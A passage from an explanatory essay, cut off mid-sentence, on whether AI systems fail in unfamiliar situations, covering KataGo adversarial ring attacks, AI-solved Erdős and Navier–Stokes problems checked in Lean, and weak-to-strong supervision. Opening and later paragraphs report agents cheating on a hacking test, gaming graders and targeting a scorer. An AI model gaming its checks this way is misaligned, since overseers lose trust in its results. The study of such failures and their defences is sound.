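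If k is 5% and h is 40%, for example, cheating adds 2 percentage points to the average score, about twice the advantage that seems to have been enough in CoinRun. As in CoinRun, adding more tasks would not change this figure if developers built and graded them in the same way, even if the new tasks covered many more subjects. Greater variety might even make the habit of cheating more general, since the agent would practise it in more settings.

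OpenAI plans to broaden its safety data and change what it rewards. It is training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks. It is also building graders that give credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. If stopping correctly earns a score of r and a dishonest agent earns h, an honest agent scores higher on impossible tasks whenever r is greater than h. Changing the rewards looks more promising than broader data alone because it removes the incentive to be dishonest.

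Rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible requires a grader that can identify impossible tasks. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some of the 198 may be impossible and others just very hard, and METR notes that telling the difference is not always easy, even for the people who build such tests. If a task is beyond human ability, people may not know whether a solution exists. A grader that rewards stopping would then also reward agents for giving up on problems they could have solved, while one that never rewards stopping would keep giving them a reason to look for another way to pass.

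## Go programs that train on their own games

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A group of connected stones is removed when it has no empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules determine the winner however strong the players are, so a program can practise against itself and grade every game without a human judge. The best programs now play far better than any person, which makes playing at their level a task beyond human ability. Anyone can still check who won, and the only consequence of a failure is a lost game.

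### How a program produces its own data

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from the games of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the aim as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The method, called self-play, works roughly as follows:

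1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. The program uses these suggestions to search ahead, then picks a move. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
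5. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network has a slightly stronger player to imitate throughout training. Its opponent improves at the same rate, which keeps the games close. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, says this process is hard to keep stable but faster than starting from human grandmasters' games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 and had created new moves along the way, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

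Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A program that played a billion games of 250 moves would produce at most 2.5 × 10¹¹ of them, so almost every exact arrangement of stones it later encounters is new. Self-play can still give good coverage if most positions in real games closely resemble positions from the program's own games.

In ordinary games, this training seems to prevent unfamiliar situations. KataGo, a free program first published in 2019, trains in much the same way and is still improving. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports, but he began each game with a two-stone handicap. He had asked for it because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. In the game Shin lost, KataGo's second move was so unusual that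 it made a month of preparation useless. He thought the move was slightly bad, but it led him away from the positions he had studied.

### The objection without human data

Self-play suggests a stronger version of the objection, which no longer depends on people to supply the data:

1. A system can generate its own training data by acting, if rules or a checker can score the results.
2. As the system improves, so do the data, which therefore come to include situations that no person has produced.
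3. So broad coverage is possible even for tasks beyond human ability, and failures from unfamiliar situations need little worry there either.

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, extend the idea beyond games in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI systems to rely less and less on data from people and to improve by interacting with the world, according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reports that they see such agents as the path to superhuman intelligence. The essay builds partly on AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, where a proof checker can score answers as reliably as the rules of Go score games.

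This is mainly an argument about how systems can become more capable. The amended objection also requires them to become reliable, and there is a theoretical reason to hope that self-play can make them both. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain idealised forms of self-play provably approach a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. If a program reached one, no sequence of moves could give an opponent an advantage on average, even if it led to unfamiliar positions.

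Real self-play may fall short of this. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat its current self may go from rock to paper to scissors and back without becoming harder to beat. Some researchers expected this problem to fade in games like Go as players became stronger, because strong players of these games usually beat weak ones.

### An adversary that plays badly and wins

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that expectation by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed and had the adversary play it repeatedly. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, and in the games it could only place stones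 or pass, like any player.

The adversary started with a random network and would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough, and later let KataGo search further ahead.

Their first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This adversary found a more serious weakness.

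The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. The adversary's results were:

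| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The no-search result is from games with the rule against early passing in place. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

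The adversary is not a good Go player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, the team's published game records. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so even at the highest level, Go players can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

How far a program falls short of a Nash equilibrium has a standard measure:

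exploitability = the best possible opponent's average score − its average score against perfect play

If a win counts as 1 and the players swap colours, two perfect players each average 0.5. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. Go is too large a game to compute the exact figure, so researchers can only train attackers and measure how often they win.

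People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat another program, Leela Zero, and other players have since used ring attacks against several other programs. The adversary, which loses to novices, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without any training against it.

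### Why self-play missed the ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling the last one. The network has to count a group's liberties to judge whether the group is safe. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. It could count liberties by passing running totals along the stones.

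This works when the stones form a line or a branching shape, because each total stops at an end. In a ring, a total can travel back to where it started, so the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then seem to have twelve or eighteen, and so appear safe. Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but has no proof of it.

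Counting properly and counting with repeats give the same answer when there is no large ring, much as the coin and the end of the level coincided throughout training in CoinRun. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. If counting with repeats lost every one of those games, it would lower the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 in the CoinRun example. A simpler method that fails so rarely can easily survive training.

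Self-play also makes the mistake hard to discover. Both sides use the same network, so the side that could attack a ring misjudges it just as badly as the side that owns it. Each expects the attack to fail, and the program seldom tries it. Two strong copies also have little reason to play the odd moves that lead to such positions in the first place. Write π for KataGo's way of playing and a for the adversary's. The distribution shift is then

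P(x | π, π) ≠ P(x | π, a)

where x is a position, the left side describes games between two copies of KataGo, and the right side describes games between KataGo and the adversary. The rules and the board are the same on both sides. Changing the opponent was enough to make the positions unfamiliar.

More human data would probably not have helped much. Wu says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and usually makes news. But people can explain the danger to a beginner in a few sentences, and the beginner can then avoid it.

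### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from positions where a ring attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found other forms of the attack. The network's judgement of such positions changed dramatically within two months, but Wu explained in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that most of the improvement at first came in positions a few moves before the capture. He expected successive networks to improve on progressively earlier positions.

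By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the repaired KataGo, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired version. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. The first was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. For the second defence, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

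New attacks beat every defence at some level of search:

| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with newly found attacks added, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
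| Nine rounds, against the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not a ranking, because some attackers trained for much longer than others. Even a win rate below 50% reveals a flaw, because these attackers win when their opponents make blunders that a person would avoid. The amount of search made a large difference in some cases. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work.

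Most of the new attacks used rings of a different size or shape, or with different stones inside. People find these differences slight and defend against all of them in much the same way, but the defended networks did not apply what they had learned about one ring to the next. The ring positions in KataGo's training gave the networks many chances to learn the general idea, but like Claude Sonnet 4 after its training on refusals, they learned something narrower than the examples seemed to teach.

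In the "gift attack", which does not use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The network's input directly marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the information it needed was available. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched further.

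The transformer result weakens part of Wu's explanation. If convolution were the whole cause, a network that can relate distant points should have avoided the problem. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with identical habits gives a program little reason to explore. KataGo's developers have since released their own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, says these are significantly stronger at the same search settings. Greater strength does not show that they resist ring attacks, since KataGo was already stronger than any person when the first such attack beat it.

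### Whether more training would finish the job

There are good reasons to think the weakness is a defect that further training shrinks. Defending against any one known attack is easy. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo, with at least 16 visits, won most games against the adversary it had trained against, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. This is evidence against a comparison made by a commenter on the forum version of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, who likened training away the weakness to squeezing a balloon. If training had only moved the weakness around, old attacks should have started working again.

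The defences also increased the computing needed to find new attacks. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so the defenders' main problem may have been too few attacks to practise on. Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks faster, or training against a varied population of opponents rather than copies of one program. Results from language models are somewhat encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that models grew steadily more resistant to malicious instructions on held-out tests when they trained against an attacker that was also improving.

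The other reading is that coverage stays incomplete even in a closed game. After nine rounds, a separately trained attacker using less than 5% of the defender's computing still won 81% of games at moderate search, and it found another kind of ring. The gift attack counts more against the hopeful reading, because preparing for rings gave KataGo no protection against it. Nobody knows how many such weaknesses remain. The Good-Turing estimate can't be used to predict this, because an attacker deliberately changes the distribution of positions. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a related weakness in self-play programs for small poker variants and other simple games. When an adversary took away some of their most important moves, the programs played badly and did not recover with extended training.

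On any of these readings, the next attack will probably work. They differ over how much computing attacks will need as defences improve. If each round of defence makes the next attack need much more computing, KataGo will eventually be safe for practical purposes, even if some losing positions remain. If an attacker can always succeed with a small fraction of the defender's computing, the weakness will persist. Attacks did need more computing at high search, since the separate attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits. But the last adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter of the defender's computing. These results are too little evidence to settle which reading is right, but they do show that, contrary to the amended objection, self-generated data does not guarantee coverage.

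The objection does better if it claims only that failures will be rare on average. People used KataGo for about three years before the published attack, and the researchers knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited these weaknesses. Let s be the share of games in which the opponent knows the ring trick and uses it as well as the adversary does, and let ℓ be KataGo's loss rate in other games. Its overall loss rate at 4,096 visits is then

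s · 0.973 + (1 − s) · ℓ

When s is close to zero, the trick hardly matters. If s rises to 10%, KataGo loses almost 10 games in 100 to it, even though KataGo and its training data are unchanged. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Coverage depends on who is using a system as well as on its training data, so a developer cannot rely on a single measurement of it.

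### Beyond the board

Go makes the danger look greater than it usually is, because most AI systems do not face an opponent searching for their weaknesses. A program that predicts the weather may have weaknesses as bad as KataGo's but rarely meet the conditions that expose them. Chatbots do face such opponents, because people write jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, told Scientific American that if researchers cannot fix the problem in Go, there is little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks.

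Go is also unusually favourable to the amended objection. Its rules never change, a program can play millions of games in private, and every game has a definite winner. KataGo's mistakes were therefore easy to confirm once somebody found them, and Wu could add the positions to training knowing the scores would be right. Few of the jobs developers want AI systems to do have all these advantages. For example, a system that drafts laws could argue with a copy of itself indefinitely, but no rule would determine which draft was better.

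A small experiment suggests that competition alone adds little in such a field. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compared training with and without a competing opponent. On 18 difficult cases, the competitive version at first seemed about 29% better at holding up under attack, but the advantage disappeared with more data. In a blind comparison of their answers, the judgements split 28 to 29. The samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

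Silver and Sutton's proposal avoids some of this difficulty because real-world results don't depend on what people believe. A bridge can collapse even if its designer was sure it would stand. But unlike a lost practice game, a collapsed bridge may kill people. Developers can use a simulator instead, as Waymo does for traffic, but the simulator then has to be accurate about situations that nobody has yet observed. Go programs don't have this problem because the rules they practise under fully define the game.

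## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

Open problems in mathematics closely fit the reply's description, because no human-made dataset contains their solutions. Mathematics also shares Go's main advantage, which is that results can be checked automatically. AI systems solved many open problems in 2026. Most failed attempts wasted only time and computing power.

### Sixty-eight problems of Paul Erdős

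The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 were still open in August 2026. They vary widely in difficulty, and many of the ones AI systems had solved earlier were obscure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore asked Bloom to choose the open problems he considered most significant and difficult, and he chose 68.

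Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports on five models that each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The fixed list matters because it includes the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the test, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.

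Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Subject | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of two numbers | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
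| 548 | Trees inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems all failed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, counting all sources, and many of these solutions came from a large release by OpenAI that month.

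Astra's failure rate in the original test was 97%, so the reply is right that systems usually fail at such tasks. But these failures did no damage, because Epoch AI accepted only proofs that passed an automatic check.

### How a computer checks a proof

Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a moment, but finding those factors from 8,051 takes much longer. Proofs are also easier to check than to find. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that every step follows fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. This checking requires no insight into why the proof works or how anyone could have found it.

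Epoch AI's test works as follows:

1. The testers write a formal statement of the problem in Lean.
2. The model submits a proof of that statement or of its opposite.
3. A program called Comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
4. The kernel checks the whole proof from the beginning, on a separate system that the model cannot alter.

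The last two steps guard against a model cheating, for example by redefining a term to make the problem trivial. This seems a sensible precaution after the attack on Hugging Face.

People still have to write the formal statement correctly, and it is easy to introduce a small difference. For Problem 548, Cummings (2026) notes in *The Erdős–Sós Conjecture* that the official Lean version sometimes requires half a link more than the original conjecture does. Astra's proof happens to cover the original too, but Comparator would have accepted a proof that did not.

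Writing a proof in Lean can also be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the 18-page version could cite. Astra may therefore have failed on some problems because it couldn't translate a proof into Lean, rather than because it couldn't find one.

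### Using the checker in training

Developers can use Lean to set the reward in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and each attempt receives 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Human graders could not easily score so many attempts. Tao said in 2025 of grading long proofs for training, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. One contest that relied on human judgement needed thirty experts to referee 39 submissions.

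The model can learn from a problem only if it sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a chance s of success, the chance of at least one accepted proof in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, that figure falls to about 0.6%, and the model will usually learn nothing. Developers therefore need problems just within the model's reach, and harder ones as it improves. In Go, self-play provides this progression automatically. It is unclear how much of Astra's skill came from this kind of training.

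The checker also has to be very reliable, because most attempts at a hard problem are wrong. Suppose that every attempt produces an answer, that all the right answers pass, and that a share e of the wrong ones also pass. Then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − s) · e ÷ (s + (1 − s) · e)

If 3% of answers are correct, a check that lets through one wrong answer in ten leaves 76% of accepted answers wrong. A check that lets through one in a thousand leaves about 3% wrong. An expert who catches nine errors in ten would be a useful referee for ordinary work, but if that expert's verdicts decided the rewards here, most rewards would go to wrong answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review, and that review is slow.

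### A conjecture about trees

Problem 548 is about graphs, which can be pictured as parties where some of the guests are friends. A tree is a pattern of t people linked together by friendships without any closed loops, such as a chain of four people, or one person with three friends. In the early 1960s, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that if guests have more than t − 2 friends at the party on average, the party contains every tree of t people.

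The required average cannot be any lower. For t = 4, suppose the guests come in separate trios of mutual friends. Everyone then has exactly two friends, which equals t − 2, but a tree of four guests cannot fit in a group of three.

Wood (2026) explains in *The Erdős–Sós Theorem* that an average of 2t − 2 is easily enough. Roughly halving that number took about sixty years. Four mathematicians announced a long proof for large trees in the 1990s but never published it. Bruce Reed and Maya Stein proved the conjecture for large networks in which the tree takes up a sizeable share of the guests. They say in *The Erdős-Sós conjecture in dense graphs* (2026) that they used no AI and had finished before the announcement of Astra's proof, which covers every case.

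Astra's proof fits on about two pages. In Cummings's version it runs roughly as follows:

1. Pick one person in the tree as its root. Let the guests arrive in random order.
2. Stop as soon as the guests present include a copy of the tree with the first arrival as its root. Count the first arrival's friends who came before that moment, and call them early friends. If no copy ever appears, all of the first arrival's friends are early.
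3. Prove that the average number of early friends is at most t − 2, whatever the party.
4. Suppose the party does not contain the tree. Then every friend is early. The first arrival is a random guest, so the average number of friends is also at most t − 2. A party with a higher average must therefore contain the tree.

Most of the work is in step 3, which builds up from small trees to larger ones. In a tree of two people, the first friend to arrive completes the tree, so there are no early friends, and t − 2 is also zero. When the root of a larger tree has several branches, split the tree there into two smaller trees of t₁ and t₂ people. Both include the root, so t₁ + t₂ = t + 1. Wait until the first smaller tree appears, then look for the second among later arrivals. The average number of early friends is at most

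(t₁ − 2) + (t₂ − 2) + 1 = t − 2

where the extra 1 allows for a friend who arrives at the changeover between the two searches. The second search needs arrivals as random as the first. Frederickson (2026), in *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings*, shows this by rearranging the guests in a way that can always be undone, so that no order becomes more likely than another. When the root has only one branch, reversing part of the order moves the root to its neighbour, and removing the old root leaves a smaller tree. This again adds at most 1.

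Induction, random orders and reversible rearrangements are all standard tools. The proof also uses a root, which makes the claim stronger but easier to prove. Cummings calls this "a classic strategy in combinatorics". The new part was the choice of what to count. Frederickson writes that the short proof shocked many. Mathematicians soon simplified it and extended it to related conjectures. Astra also used the method to prove a more general conjecture about hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two points.

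### Whether the proof lay outside the training data

The question was familiar because mathematicians had written dozens of papers about it, and the methods were familiar too. But as far as anyone knows, no human-made data contained the complete proof.

The proof could have been out-of-distribution even if it recombined familiar steps. Every Lean proof is a chain of permitted steps from a few axioms, so if familiar steps were enough to make a proof in-distribution, no theorem with a Lean proof could ever be unfamiliar. Choosing the steps is also difficult. If a proof requires ten choices and each has 20 plausible options, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences, and knowing every option is not enough to tell which sequence works.

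Astra's proof therefore seems to have been outside the training data in the sense relevant to the reply, because no person had supplied it or anything close to it. The reply's first three steps are sound, but they do not show that a system will fail. Methods that people recorded for other purposes can be enough to reach results that nobody recorded, which makes broad human-made data more useful for such tasks than the reply implies.

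It is harder to say how new the ideas were. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even famous problems may be solved by "a small tweak of existing methods" that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to recognise a new idea. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and its relation to earlier work is still unclear.

The tree problem may also have been within human ability. People can follow the proof in an afternoon, and someone might well have found it eventually. Astra solved a problem that people had not solved, which is weaker evidence about tasks that no person could do.

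### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests the opposite combination, using games that people can solve but that are meant to be new to the model. People can solve all of the games, and the model has to work out how to play them. The best score was 0.50% when the test launched in March 2026, according to figures revised in April by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

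The foundation reported a second score for Astra the same day, 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The foundation compares models using the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The Provider Adapter harness also lets a model use its own company's tools for managing what it remembers. OpenAI reports that two such settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed a long history.

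The same model got both scores, so many of its failures under the Standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had already worked out, rather than from the games being new. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games, which would make the test more familiar than it was in March. Even so, a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months shows that b, the failure rate in uncovered situations, can fall quickly, so an argument that relies on systems doing badly in unfamiliar situations needs regular updating.

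### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up" under these equations, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", had proved that a smooth flow can blow up, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI has published the paper and the Lean version and says it will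 not claim the prize.

Mathematicians think the proof is correct but disagree about how much it settles. The proof uses a precisely designed external force to make the fluid blow up. The official wording of the problem allows such a force, but most experts wanted to know what happens without one. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre: "The most important problem is unsolved." Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Diego Córdoba, whose earlier work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa laid out the approach, is more favourable and points out that all known fluids are under some external force.

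Lean could not have caught this, because the proof does establish the statement Lean was given. Solving the problem as the prize worded it did not answer the question most experts cared about, much as reaching the end of a level in CoinRun does not always mean getting the coin. Here, the people who wrote the problem had explicitly allowed the easier version, so the model's solution was legitimate.

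The proof may also have depended more on recent human work than the tree proof did. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had just used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, with help from AI, to solve a related problem about frictionless fluids. They alleged that OpenAI had used their unpublished ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they were right, the model would have had access to more of the solution than had been published.

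The 166-page manuscript has been hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "The paper is not written for humans". Lei and Ren (2026) have since explained the first half of the argument in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, where they call the work a major advance. Their *Part II*, which followed in November, explains the rest. They claim no original mathematics. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) already uses OpenAI's theorem to obtain a new result.

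### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one problem, the manuscripts answer about 9% of them. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

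One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, would lower that bound to 1/2. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal". This result was an exception to the fixed procedure, and people edited the manuscript to make it easier to read.

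Only about 300 of the results had Lean proofs, and researchers found nonsensical explanations and some results that others had already published, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. One senior mathematician found a paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

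thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Three cases are not many, and experts may take years to read the rest. But the withdrawals fit what one would expect, since the same model wrote the checked and unchecked papers and presented both as finished proofs. A reader who judged the unchecked papers by the model's record on the checked ones would be too confident in them.

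### Good proofs and good conduct

The same caution applies more strongly to behaviour. Training with Lean as the checker rewards a model for proofs that pass, but not for describing unchecked results honestly or staying within its permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled at automatically scored tasks, and many used that skill to target the scorer. Success at checkable tasks is evidence of ability, and greater ability makes any bad conduct more dangerous.

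No program can check an economic policy the way Lean checks a proof. Developers could ask people to judge policies instead, but if good policies are as rare among a system's proposals as good proofs were among Astra's attempts, a judge who wrongly approves one bad policy in ten would approve more bad policies than good ones.

Failure also matters less in mathematics than in high-stakes decisions, which can't be discarded after they go wrong. Astra can fail at 66 out of 68 problems and still be useful, because Epoch AI can discard the failures and pay for another attempt.

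## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements

When no program can mark the work, as with an economic policy, developers have to train on human judgements and hope the training carries over to work people can't judge. People could mark everything, though many of their marks on the hardest work would be wrong, or they could mark only the work they find easy and leave the rest out of training.

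Researchers can't test either approach directly on tasks beyond human ability, because nobody could grade the results. They therefore use stand-ins, such as a small model supervising a larger one, on questions whose answers they already know. A failure in these experiments only lowers a test score.

### OpenAI's small supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The experiment works as follows:

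1. Train a small model on questions with correct answers. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor answer new questions. Its answers, including the wrong ones, become the labels.
3. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, roughly the best the student could do.

The researchers then calculate

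performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a model's accuracy. If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the result is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The measure can hide a high failure rate, since the student in this example still gets one question in four wrong.

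The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the typical figure from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap in size was largest |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next |
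| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The chatbot task is the closest to judging open-ended work. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they would prefer, and then grades the chatbot's answers. If a large reward model judges little better than its supervisor, it will pass the supervisor's mistakes on to the chatbot. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

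The chatbot figure rose to between 30% and 40% when training was also stopped at the point where the student was most accurate. The paper calls this cheating because finding that point requires the correct answers.

### Why a student can outperform its supervisor

It may seem odd that a model can learn from labels that are only 60% correct and end up 75% correct. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer. Let w be the share of labels that are right, r the share of right labels the student agrees with, and c the share of wrong labels it agrees with. Then

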